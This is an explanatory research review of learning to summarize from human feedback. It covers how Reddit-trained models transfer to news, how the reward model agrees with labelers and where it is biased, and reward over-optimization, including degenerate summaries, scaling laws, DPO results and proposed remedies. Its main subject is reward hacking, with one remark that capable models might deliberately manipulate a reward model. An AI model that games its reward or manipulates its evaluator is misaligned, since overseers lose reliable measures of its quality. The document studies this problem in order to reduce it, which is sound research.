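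For Reddit posts, labelers had chosen between a model's summary and the reference. That would have worked poorly for news articles, because the Reddit models' summaries had about half as many tokens as those from models trained on news, and labelers would largely have been deciding how long a summary should be. The team instead asked them to rate each summary separately, from 1 to 7, on the same four qualities as before. It told them to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran together, since the references had started out as bullet points.

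### The ratings

The last column shows how much higher a system's longer summaries scored than its shorter ones, per 100 extra characters.

| System | Learned to summarize from | Average characters | Overall rating | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | News references | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Reference summaries | – | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | News references | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
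| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | Reddit TL;DRs and comparisons | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion | Reddit TL;DRs and comparisons | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | Examples in its input | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | Reddit TL;DRs | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |

The larger human feedback model scored close to a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. It beat the supervised Reddit model by 0.84 points. Even the smaller human feedback model beat both 6.7-billion-parameter models trained without human feedback or news summaries.

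Imitating Reddit authors seems to have helped little with summarizing news. At 6.7 billion parameters, the supervised Reddit model scored lower than the model with no fine-tuning, although that model had the advantage of sample articles with good summaries in its input. At 1.3 billion parameters, the supervised model scored slightly higher, 4.26 to 4.11.

Length explains some of the human feedback model's lead over the supervised Reddit model. Its summaries were 48 characters longer, which would add 0.18 points at the rate the supervised model's score rose with length, or 0.42 points at the human feedback model's rate. This is between a fifth and a half of the lead.

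One of the paper's random samples is a Daily Mail story about a Dutch company, TransIP, that hired a pair of pole-dancing robots for an event in Shoreditch, London. The reference summary, which received a score of 3, says the robots are made of old car parts, have CCTV cameras for heads and were created by an artist for a show. It omits the company and the event.

The news-trained supervised model made the same kind of mistake. Its summary covered the artist's show, the hire price and the car parts, but not who hired the robots or why, and scored 4. The larger human feedback model wrote that the company "hired pole dancing robots to entertain Tech enthusiasts at its London event" and scored 5. T5's summary included the company, the event, the price and the artist, and scored 7.

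The pretrained model also scored 5 on this article, with a plain sentence about a Dutch firm hiring robots for an event in London. It scored only 2 on the paper's other news sample, about a family removed from a plane because their 19-month-old daughter was crying. Its summary included an invented son who refused to wear a seatbelt and an invented demand for a doctor's note. The larger human feedback model summarized the story accurately and scored 6.

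### Would longer summaries have beaten the references?

In its blog post, OpenAI wrote that labelers rated the larger human feedback model's summaries above the reference summaries once the team controlled for length. The paper says only that the model would probably do better if it wrote longer summaries.

The published figures show roughly where the stronger claim comes from. The references are 139 characters longer on average, and the model's summaries gained 0.87 points per 100 characters, so at equal length its rating would be

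$$5.25 + 1.39 \times 0.87 \approx 6.46$$

This is far above the references' 5.54. It is also above T5 and even lead-3, which scored 6.23.

However, the model wrote almost no summaries as long as 314 characters. The standard deviation of its summary lengths was 30 characters, so 314 is more than four and a half standard deviations above its average. The team had also trained it to stay within 48 tokens, or a little over 200 characters. The estimate therefore extrapolates a trend among short summaries well past the longest ones the model could normally produce.

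Applying the same calculation to the smaller human feedback model shows how unreliable it is. The model gains 1.28 points per 100 characters, so its rating at 314 characters would be about 6.75, which would put the weaker model ahead of the stronger one.

The gains from added length probably shrink as summaries get longer. Another ten words can help a lot when a summary leaves out an important fact, but they help less when it already covers the main points. The three systems in the table that averaged 300 characters or more gained only 0.14 to 0.37 points per 100 characters. At those rates, the larger human feedback model would score between 5.44 and 5.76, which could be above or below the score of the reference summaries.

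Estimating the other systems' scores for shorter summaries is safer, because all of them wrote some summaries of around 175 characters. By the same method, the references would score about 5.35 at that length, T5 about 5.50 and the news-trained supervised model about 4.94. The human feedback model, at 5.25, would be roughly level with the references, somewhat behind T5 and ahead of the news-trained model of its own size.

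These estimates compare summaries of different articles, and articles that get short summaries may be easier to summarize. Still, the estimates fit the blog post's claim less well than the paper's statement that the model nearly matched T5 at similar lengths.

### What the model had to carry over

OpenAI pointed out that its models had already been trained on news articles during pretraining, so they didn't depend on Reddit posts to learn how journalists write. This can't explain the human-feedback model's lead over the supervised Reddit model, which had the same pretraining. Only the human-feedback model was also trained on human comparisons, and most, or at least half, of the benefit of that training on news remains after adjusting for summary length.

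The people judging the summaries hadn't changed much either, since the team used its own labelers for the news ratings. Their overall ratings again closely followed coverage, so a model that had learned on Reddit to include more of the important information would get credit for it on news as well. The test shows that the labelers' preferences carried over to a new kind of text, but it doesn't show that newspaper readers would share them.

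Copying is a more interesting case. It pays on CNN/DM, as lead-3 shows, and the human feedback model had been trained to earn high ratings. But it had learned on Reddit, where copying doesn't pay, and it mostly kept to its own words. The overlap in neighboring word pairs between its summaries and the articles was 51%, compared with 57% for the supervised Reddit model and 76% for the pretrained one. (The smaller human feedback model copied more, at 65%.)

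The news results support Stiennon and colleagues' conclusion that their models were "not unreasonably specialized" in relationship advice, the subject of most of their training posts. The models' summaries nearly matched the reference summaries in quality, but this is weaker evidence of skill because many of the references leave out the main point.

### News summaries after 2020

Later studies confirmed that a model could write good news summaries without training on CNN/DM. Goyal and colleagues collected 100 CNN articles from 2022, too recent for the models to have seen, and compared three models on them. BRIO was a leading system fine-tuned on CNN/DM, T0 was trained on many tasks including CNN/DM, and the third was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. GPT-3 received only the article and a request for a three-sentence summary.

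Three people compared the summaries of each article, and the majority picked GPT-3's as the best for 58% of articles, BRIO's for 36% and T0's for 8%, with occasional ties. The judges often disagreed, and all three chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of articles. GPT-3's summaries were about 16% longer than BRIO's, which may have made judges more likely to pick them. On the standard datasets, GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L than the fine-tuned systems, so the usual benchmark would have ranked it below the systems the judges liked less.

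Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate summaries from ten language models. The CNN/DM reference summaries averaged 3.94 out of 5 for relevance and 3.20 for coherence, lower than those of every fine-tuned or instruction-tuned model in the study. The researchers then hired freelance writers to produce better summaries. On the whole, judges rated the best model's summaries about as highly as the freelancers', although individual judges consistently preferred one or the other. The 2020 experiment did not include a comparison with careful human writers.

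Training mattered more than model size in this study too. Without examples, an instruction-tuned model with 350 million parameters scored 4.26 for relevance, while the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 3.50. But GPT-3 scored 4.34 when given five examples, so its low score without them came partly from failing to identify the task. In one case it wrote a summary, then added an unrelated question.

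Neither study tests transfer from one domain to another, because the instruction-tuned models had been trained on many tasks, probably including summarization. But both studies make the 2020 result less surprising. A model could learn to summarize news well without imitating the CNN/DM references, and imitating them may have made some systems' summaries worse.

### Repeating the test with other models

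Because OpenAI released its comparisons, other researchers could train new models on them and repeat the test of transfer from Reddit to CNN/DM. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used GPT-4 to choose between each model's summary and the reference summary. The model trained with human feedback beat the supervised one on Reddit and on news, but both models did worse on news by similar amounts.

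Stiennon and colleagues wrote that human feedback models "generalize much better" than supervised ones. This could mean that they perform better in the new domain, or that their performance drops less when they move to it. For summaries, the LLaMA experiment supports only the first meaning. When Kirk and colleagues tested models on following instructions, human feedback reduced the drop, but only in the harder of two tests, where each request contained several steps.

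*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, reports weaker transfer. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on OpenAI's comparisons beat the reference summaries 57% of the time on Reddit posts but only 26% of the time on news articles. With DPO, the figures were 61% and 36%. GPT-4 was again the judge, and its instructions favored concise summaries, so the Reddit models' brevity is unlikely to explain the low scores on news. Training on the same comparisons evidently didn't guarantee good performance on news.

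Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two newer models with several methods, including GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each output against others for the same text instead of using a value network. The table gives the percentage of summaries from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that another language model, GPT-5-nano, preferred to the references. The three versions trained on comparisons had first learned to imitate Reddit TL;DRs.

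| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45% | 16% |
| Imitation of Reddit TL;DRs | 60% | 36% |
| DPO on Reddit comparisons | 90% | 58% |
| GRPO on Reddit comparisons | 63% | 59% |
| PPO on Reddit comparisons | 44% | 60% |
| Imitation of Reddit and news references | 62% | 57% |
| Imitation of a larger model's news summaries | 96% | 83% |

All three methods of learning from Reddit comparisons raised the score on news by more than 20 points, without a single news example. This is the same pattern as in 2020. (PPO made the model worse on Reddit, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training, so that row is a poor guide to how PPO normally behaves.)

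DPO and GRPO do equally well on news, but DPO does much better on Reddit. DPO's score therefore falls further between the two, by 32 points compared with 4 for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from these drops that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, specialize too much in the original domain. On these figures, though, someone who wanted news summaries would have no reason to prefer GRPO.

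The benefit also depends on the model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 39% on news after learning to imitate Reddit TL;DRs. Adding PPO raised the score to only 42%, and GRPO to 43%.

Training on news mattered more than the choice of method. For Llama, imitating a mixture of Reddit and news references worked about as well on news as learning from Reddit comparisons. Imitating news summaries written by a larger model worked far better, even with a tenth of the data. The improvement came partly from training on news articles, since imitating the same larger model's summaries of Reddit posts scored only 44% on news.

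After DPO on the larger model's news summaries, Llama's summaries became less varied. Those about a Greek island, food fads and football technology all began with "The article discusses". GPT-5-nano didn't penalize this. The researchers had checked its judgments against people's only for question answering, so the exact win rates for summaries are somewhat uncertain.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that learning from human feedback generalizes better with more data, assuming a simplified reward model and data that cover the relevant features. Reddit posts may not cover everything that matters in a news summary, which suggests one reason why training data from news articles helps.

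Karouzos and colleagues also tested two other kinds of transfer. In one, Llama models trained on answers to engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions as on engineering ones, but the pretrained model had done just as well on cooking. When the judge was told to penalize answers in the wrong style, the DPO model's score fell from 61% to 58%. One of its answers, for example, explained the vegetables under a roast turkey mainly as a way to control fat, smoke and fire.

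The other test concerned safety. The researchers trained Llama with GRPO on comparisons of answers about cybercrime, then gave it prompts about violence and physical harm. It answered 40% of these safely, compared with 33% before training. Even on cybercrime prompts, it answered only 44% safely, so the training had produced little improvement that could transfer.

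## What the reward model learned, and what happened when it was pushed too far

Because a model trained with human feedback can be only as good as the scores it was trained on, Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward model separately. They checked how often its scores matched labelers' choices, altered summaries to see which changes affected the scores, and trained policies to achieve much higher scores than they would in normal training.

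### Agreement with labelers

The first test used pairs of summaries that one model had written for the same text. The team counted how often each automatic method gave the higher score to the summary a labeler had chosen. Guessing would match the labeler's choice half the time. Using a single model makes the test harder, because a method can't succeed just by recognizing which of two models usually writes better.

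All the summaries in the table come from models with 6.7 billion parameters. The last row uses the probability that the supervised baseline of that size gives to each summary.

| Method | Reddit, supervised baseline | Reddit, human feedback model | News, supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
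| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Choosing the one that copies more | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Log probability | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. (Its small lead in the middle column isn't meaningful, because the labelers' figure there has a standard error of 6 points.) The majority view of at least three labelers did better. On summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, it matched another labeler's choice 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

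Everyone found the human feedback model's summaries harder to compare, probably because fewer of them had obvious faults. The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by 7 points but stayed well above chance. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell from about 57% to 50%, which is no better than chance. A researcher who relied on ROUGE could no longer have measured progress once the summaries became good.

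Log probability did even worse, and length is a likely reason. Each extra token multiplies a summary's probability by a number below 1, so longer summaries tend to have lower probabilities. On Reddit posts, the shorter summary had the higher probability at least 70% of the time, but labelers tended to prefer the longer one.

The reward model had learned only from comparisons of Reddit summaries, yet on news summaries it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%). Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labelers 62.4% of the time. The model had therefore learned something about news summaries beyond their length, but it beat the length rule by only about 4 points.

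In the paper's main text, the smaller reward model agreed with labelers on news 62.4% of the time. A table in the appendix gives 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the main text apparently has the wrong figure.

The team also trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest added about 11.

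Doubling the data again would have taken the team thousands more labeler hours to gain about one point. A larger reward model needs no new labels, but reinforcement learning with it takes more compute.

### Edits, swapped roles and length

Agreement rates don't show what a reward model responds to, so the team also tested it on altered summaries. Labelers made small changes to improve existing summaries, and other labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which was the edited one. They chose the edited version 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model gave it the higher score 82.8% of the time, and the smaller one did so 79.4% of the time. (The appendix gives slightly different figures for several of these tests. Those here are from the main text where it has them.)

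One summary was about a crush the writer hadn't seen in four years. It said that she doesn't like him and "I don't like her", and the editor changed the second part to "I still like her". This raised the score by 0.64, so the reward model predicted a 65% chance that a labeler would prefer the corrected summary.

The reward model also made mistakes. In another summary, the writer shows a friend a picture of a tarantula, the friend smashes the writer's phone, and the writer has now "lost a good friend". When the editor changed "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64. The paper prints seven randomly chosen small edits that changed the score by more than half a point, and in six of them the score rose.

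The reward models more easily detected summaries that swapped people's roles, so that the wrong person did or suffered something. The larger model scored the original above the swapped version 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one did so 92.9%. Such a swap would barely change a summary's ROUGE score.

In another test, the smaller reward model usually scored a post's title above the same title written twice, as it should have. The larger model, though more accurate overall, did so only 58% of the time.

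The team also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't usually want advice. The smaller model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where people ask for advice, so a question at the end was often a good sign, and the smaller model seems to have learned to reward it too widely. The larger model scored the altered version higher only about a quarter of the time.

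The best-documented bias was toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other labelers preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the improvement lengthened the summary, the model and the labelers both favored the edited version about 89% of the time.

The reward model favored longer summaries even more than the labelers did, giving too little credit for cutting unnecessary words. This may have helped push the human feedback models toward the 48-token limit.

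All these tests used summaries that were at least roughly like those in the training data. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce whatever gets a high score, including text that no labeler has judged.

### Training with weaker and weaker penalties

To find out how far they could trust the scores, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the third of their four reward models. They varied the penalty for moving away from the supervised baseline, so some policies stayed close to it and others were almost unconstrained. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to predict how often labelers would prefer each policy's summaries.

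With light optimization against the reward model, labelers liked the summaries more, as the model predicted. With further optimization, the predictions kept rising, but labelers' preferences fell behind them and then declined. This over-optimization eventually made the reward model's scores anti-correlated with human preferences, so policies with higher predicted win rates were worse.

OpenAI wrote in its 2020 blog post that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries, which Reddit authors had written. The reward model had very few human-written summaries above that level to learn from, which may be part of the reason its scores stopped being useful there.

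The paper prints summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from the baseline. One summarizes a post by an athletic 28-year-old in San Jose who has always wanted to do gymnastics and wonders if it is too late to start. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then warns about the effect on his fitness and ends with a rude plea for someone to change this "policy".

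The other summaries follow nearly the same pattern, whether they are about a landlord who won't repair a fridge or a roommate who secretly collects rent. Someone stubbornly does something unreasonable, often despite an offer of compromise, and this has bad effects on several parts of life. All eight printed examples contain three question marks in a row, the word "dumbass" and "pls".

Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that these summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. A reader could tell, for example, which one was about the fridge. But the policy's summary of the gymnastics post includes a conflict and an excuse about logistics, neither of which is in the post.

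The team didn't explain where the pattern came from. It looks like an exaggerated request for relationship advice, with a conflict, a failed attempt to resolve it, the consequences and a plea for help. A summary of a typical training post would have been more complete if it mentioned each of these. The policy may have learned to fit them all into 48 tokens, whether or not they were in the post.

This failure differed from the copying of 2019, which labelers had rewarded. No labeler had chosen summaries like the gymnastics one. The reward model mispredicted what labelers would prefer, and the policy had moved far enough from ordinary English to produce text that exposed its errors.

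At 250 nats, a 48-token summary averages about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the baseline.

The curve is valuable because people judged the summaries, which is rare in later research on over-optimization. But it covers only a few policies and a single reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and had learned from fewer comparisons than the final reward models. The curve therefore can't show how the turning point depends on the amount of data or the size of the reward model, and the team didn't propose a formula for it.

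It also doesn't show where the final reward models would have failed. Those models were also trained on summaries from newer policies, so they may have stayed reliable for longer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) later reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a policy about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The two final policies of 2020 had moved 14 and 18 nats and still wrote much better summaries than the baselines, so 10 nats is at most a rough guide.

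### Drawing many summaries and keeping the best

Best-of-N raises the reward model's score without using reinforcement learning to train a policy. The supervised baseline writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. However, a best-of-64 system has to write and score 64 summaries for every request.

A formula gives the KL divergence between best-of-N and the baseline:

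$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

It can be derived from how a summary's score ranks among everything the baseline might write for the same post. If $u$ is the share of those summaries that score lower, then a single random summary's $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N summaries falls below a given $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. A summary at position $u$ is therefore $N u^{N-1}$ times as probable under best-of-N as under the baseline.

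The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which equals $\log N$ plus $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. For the best of $N$ summaries, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With $N = 64$, this is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two summaries tie. If a model always wrote the same summary, choosing the best of many samples wouldn't change its output at all. For this reason, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a more precise estimate. The difference should be small when the model can summarize a post in many ways, none of them very likely.

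Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, best-of-N can apply only mild optimization at a reasonable cost:

| Summaries drawn | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 nats |
| 64 | 3.2 nats |
| 512 | 5.2 nats |
| 2,048 | 6.6 nats |
| 60,000 | 10 nats |
| 3.3 million | 14 nats |

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare ROUGE with three reward models as optimization targets, sampling up to 2,048 summaries per post. As N grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by any of the reward models, and were substantially worse at their best. ROUGE did worse even though it was calculated using the Reddit author's own summary of each post, which the reward models were not given.

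Best-of-N makes this a fair comparison because it depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, multiplying all the scores by ten would weaken the penalty's effect and could change the result.

The team also compared best-of-N with PPO. At the same average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, although the paper doesn't include the data. PPO had moved further from the baseline to reach that reward. It changes anything that raises the score, along with some things that don't matter, while best-of-N only selects among summaries the baseline already writes. A distance of 10 nats can therefore mean quite different amounts of optimization for the two methods.

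### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization properly takes many more human judgments than the 2020 team could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human judgments. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

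Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving. The task was following a wide range of written instructions, not summarization.

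The gold score rose and then fell, as human preferences had in 2020. This time, there was enough data to fit curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-N is approximately

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is approximately

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty. In the formula for best-of-N, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ doubles the best achievable score and allows four times as much KL divergence before the score starts to fall.

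Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, without a theory that predicted them. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

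Larger proxy reward models were harder to over-optimize. As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, so one can predict how well a larger reward model will resist over-optimization. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score at all, while using 8,000 different comparisons once improved it a lot. If the same threshold applies to summaries, the 2020 reward models were far above it, with over 64,000 comparisons.

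Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's mistakes faster. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. The researchers also warned that much more capable models might manipulate a reward model deliberately, in which case the fitted curves could fail.

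Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one. The penalty kept a policy from moving too far, but stopping training early would have done the same. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty in 2020 protected the summaries only by limiting how far the policy moved.

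### Why the score and the quality separate

Gao and colleagues considered two main explanations, using an existing classification of the ways in which a measure can fail once people optimize for it. (The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.)

The milder failure comes from noise. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then partly selects for good answers and partly for lucky errors. The expected true quality is

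$$\text{average quality} + \text{gain in proxy score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a gain of 2 points in the proxy score brings a gain of only 1 point in quality. Quality still rises, so noise of this kind can't explain why the 2020 summaries got worse.

Something else must cause quality to fall. Gao and colleagues mostly blamed answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then keep adding words long after they stop helping. The 2020 reward model's bias toward length is a mild version of this. The 250-nat summaries are probably an extreme version, in which the policy pushed several features of a good summary past the point where they make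 sense.

Optimizing an imperfect score does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall before it rises, depending on how the errors are related to the answers that optimization favors. The 2020 experiment found a rise and then a fall for one reward model.

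Treating a gold model as the truth can mislead, because the gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues list the answers one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 was a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold model gave the tornado a low score but scored the pothole above the sponge.

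One riddle is weak evidence, since the curves are averages over many questions, but it illustrates what the researchers called the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model and what people want. The proxies and the gold model were also all based on GPT-3 models, so they may have made the same mistakes, which this method can't detect. The 2020 curve avoids the problem of shared mistakes because it uses human judgments.

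### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this prevents over-optimization. The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. For each size, they tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

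Much as before, the win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the researchers let the models move far, the summaries were often best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from then on. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a simple curve based on the KL divergence. But a curve with the same shape as the formula for best-of-N fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is much better established than any particular equation for it.

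Length was part of the problem, as it had been for the 2020 reward model. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to their starting point, relied more on length as a sign of a good summary. But correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so the models were exploiting other features too.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each model ranked the summaries in held-out comparisons. Among models of the same size, ranking accuracy had no clear relationship to the quality of the summaries they wrote. DPO learns from a fixed set of summaries, and many different models can rank those correctly while behaving very differently on other text.

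This limits what the 2020 agreement rates show, because a reward model that matches labelers 70% of the time on ordinary summaries may still give absurd scores to unusual ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of reward models that write out their judgments as text, notes that several earlier evaluations separate a reward model's accuracy from the quality of the policies trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues had in effect done the same by measuring both.

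According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, over-optimization still occurs across model sizes, whether the method is reinforcement learning against a reward model, DPO, or selecting among several answers.

### Attempts to prevent it

One remedy is to use several reward models, in the hope that when one overrates a summary, the others won't. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this. It first showed that optimizing a policy can raise its scores from one reward model without raising its scores from another trained on the same comparisons. Combining the scores of several models reduced the problem.

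Combining reward models worked best when they had been pretrained separately with different random seeds. Models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning were less useful because they had more mistakes in common. Even the more varied groups didn't eliminate the problem, because all their members sometimes made the same error. For example, if labelers generally prefer longer summaries, every reward model trained on their choices will probably learn to score longer summaries higher.

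*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which combining several reward models' scores cautiously reduced over-optimization substantially, particularly when the labels contained many errors. One cautious method is to use the lowest score, so a summary does well only if every reward model scores it highly.

Another approach is to keep collecting judgments, as the 2020 team did between its batches. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two would raise the score as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around the new policy as the first one was around the original.

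*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated such rounds, using a large gold reward model in place of the labelers. The 2026 survey also reports that retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but that later rounds help less.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses an idea from economics to treat the policy like a company that exploits gaps in regulation. Frequent checks against a gold reward during training worked like audits, limiting how much the policy could gain from the proxy's mistakes. In practice, a person would have to do each check, so this is another argument for spending part of the labeling budget while the policy is still changing.

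Other methods change the training itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests two of them on Reddit summaries. Gradient regularization discourages the policy from settling where small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply. Reference resets keep a strong KL penalty, which holds the policy close to a reference model, but periodically replace that model with a more recent version of the policy. This lets the policy move far from its starting point over many resets while limiting how far it moves between them.

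Researchers have also tried to detect the bad outputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. Over-optimized answers then tend to be outliers in the reward model's internal representation, and researchers could use them as a sign to stop training. Anyone could see that the over-optimized summaries of 2020 were bad, but subtler failures might require such a detector.

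Many of these studies measured success with a gold reward model. The gradient regularization study used one with 8 billion parameters for its summaries. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes another change to the training, also used a gold model to test its method on Reddit summaries. Using a gold model makes remedies easier to compare, but a remedy could reduce the differences between the gold model and the reward model used in training without fixing the mistakes they share.

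### How far to go with a given amount of data

The 2020 team chose its KL penalty partly by trial and error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a policy should move from its starting point, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but hadn't found a simple rule for its effect.

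Their theory treats optimization as picking the best item from a large random collection. The quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about the others. Even with perfect use of the data, nobody can do better than choosing the best of those $2M$ answers.

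The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the highest of a million is only about 4.9. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

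The smaller of $K$ and the logarithm of the number of comparisons limits how much the policy can gain. If $K$ is much smaller than the logarithm, the policy isn't making full use of the comparisons. The extra movement can't bring further gain when $K$ is much larger, and it risks over-optimization. The two should therefore grow together, but doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to how far the policy should move.

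In one test, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy when drawing up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while a formula in which the peak grows in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%.

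Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than the square root when the researchers added realistic noise to the smallest proxy's labels. The larger proxies favored the square root more clearly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

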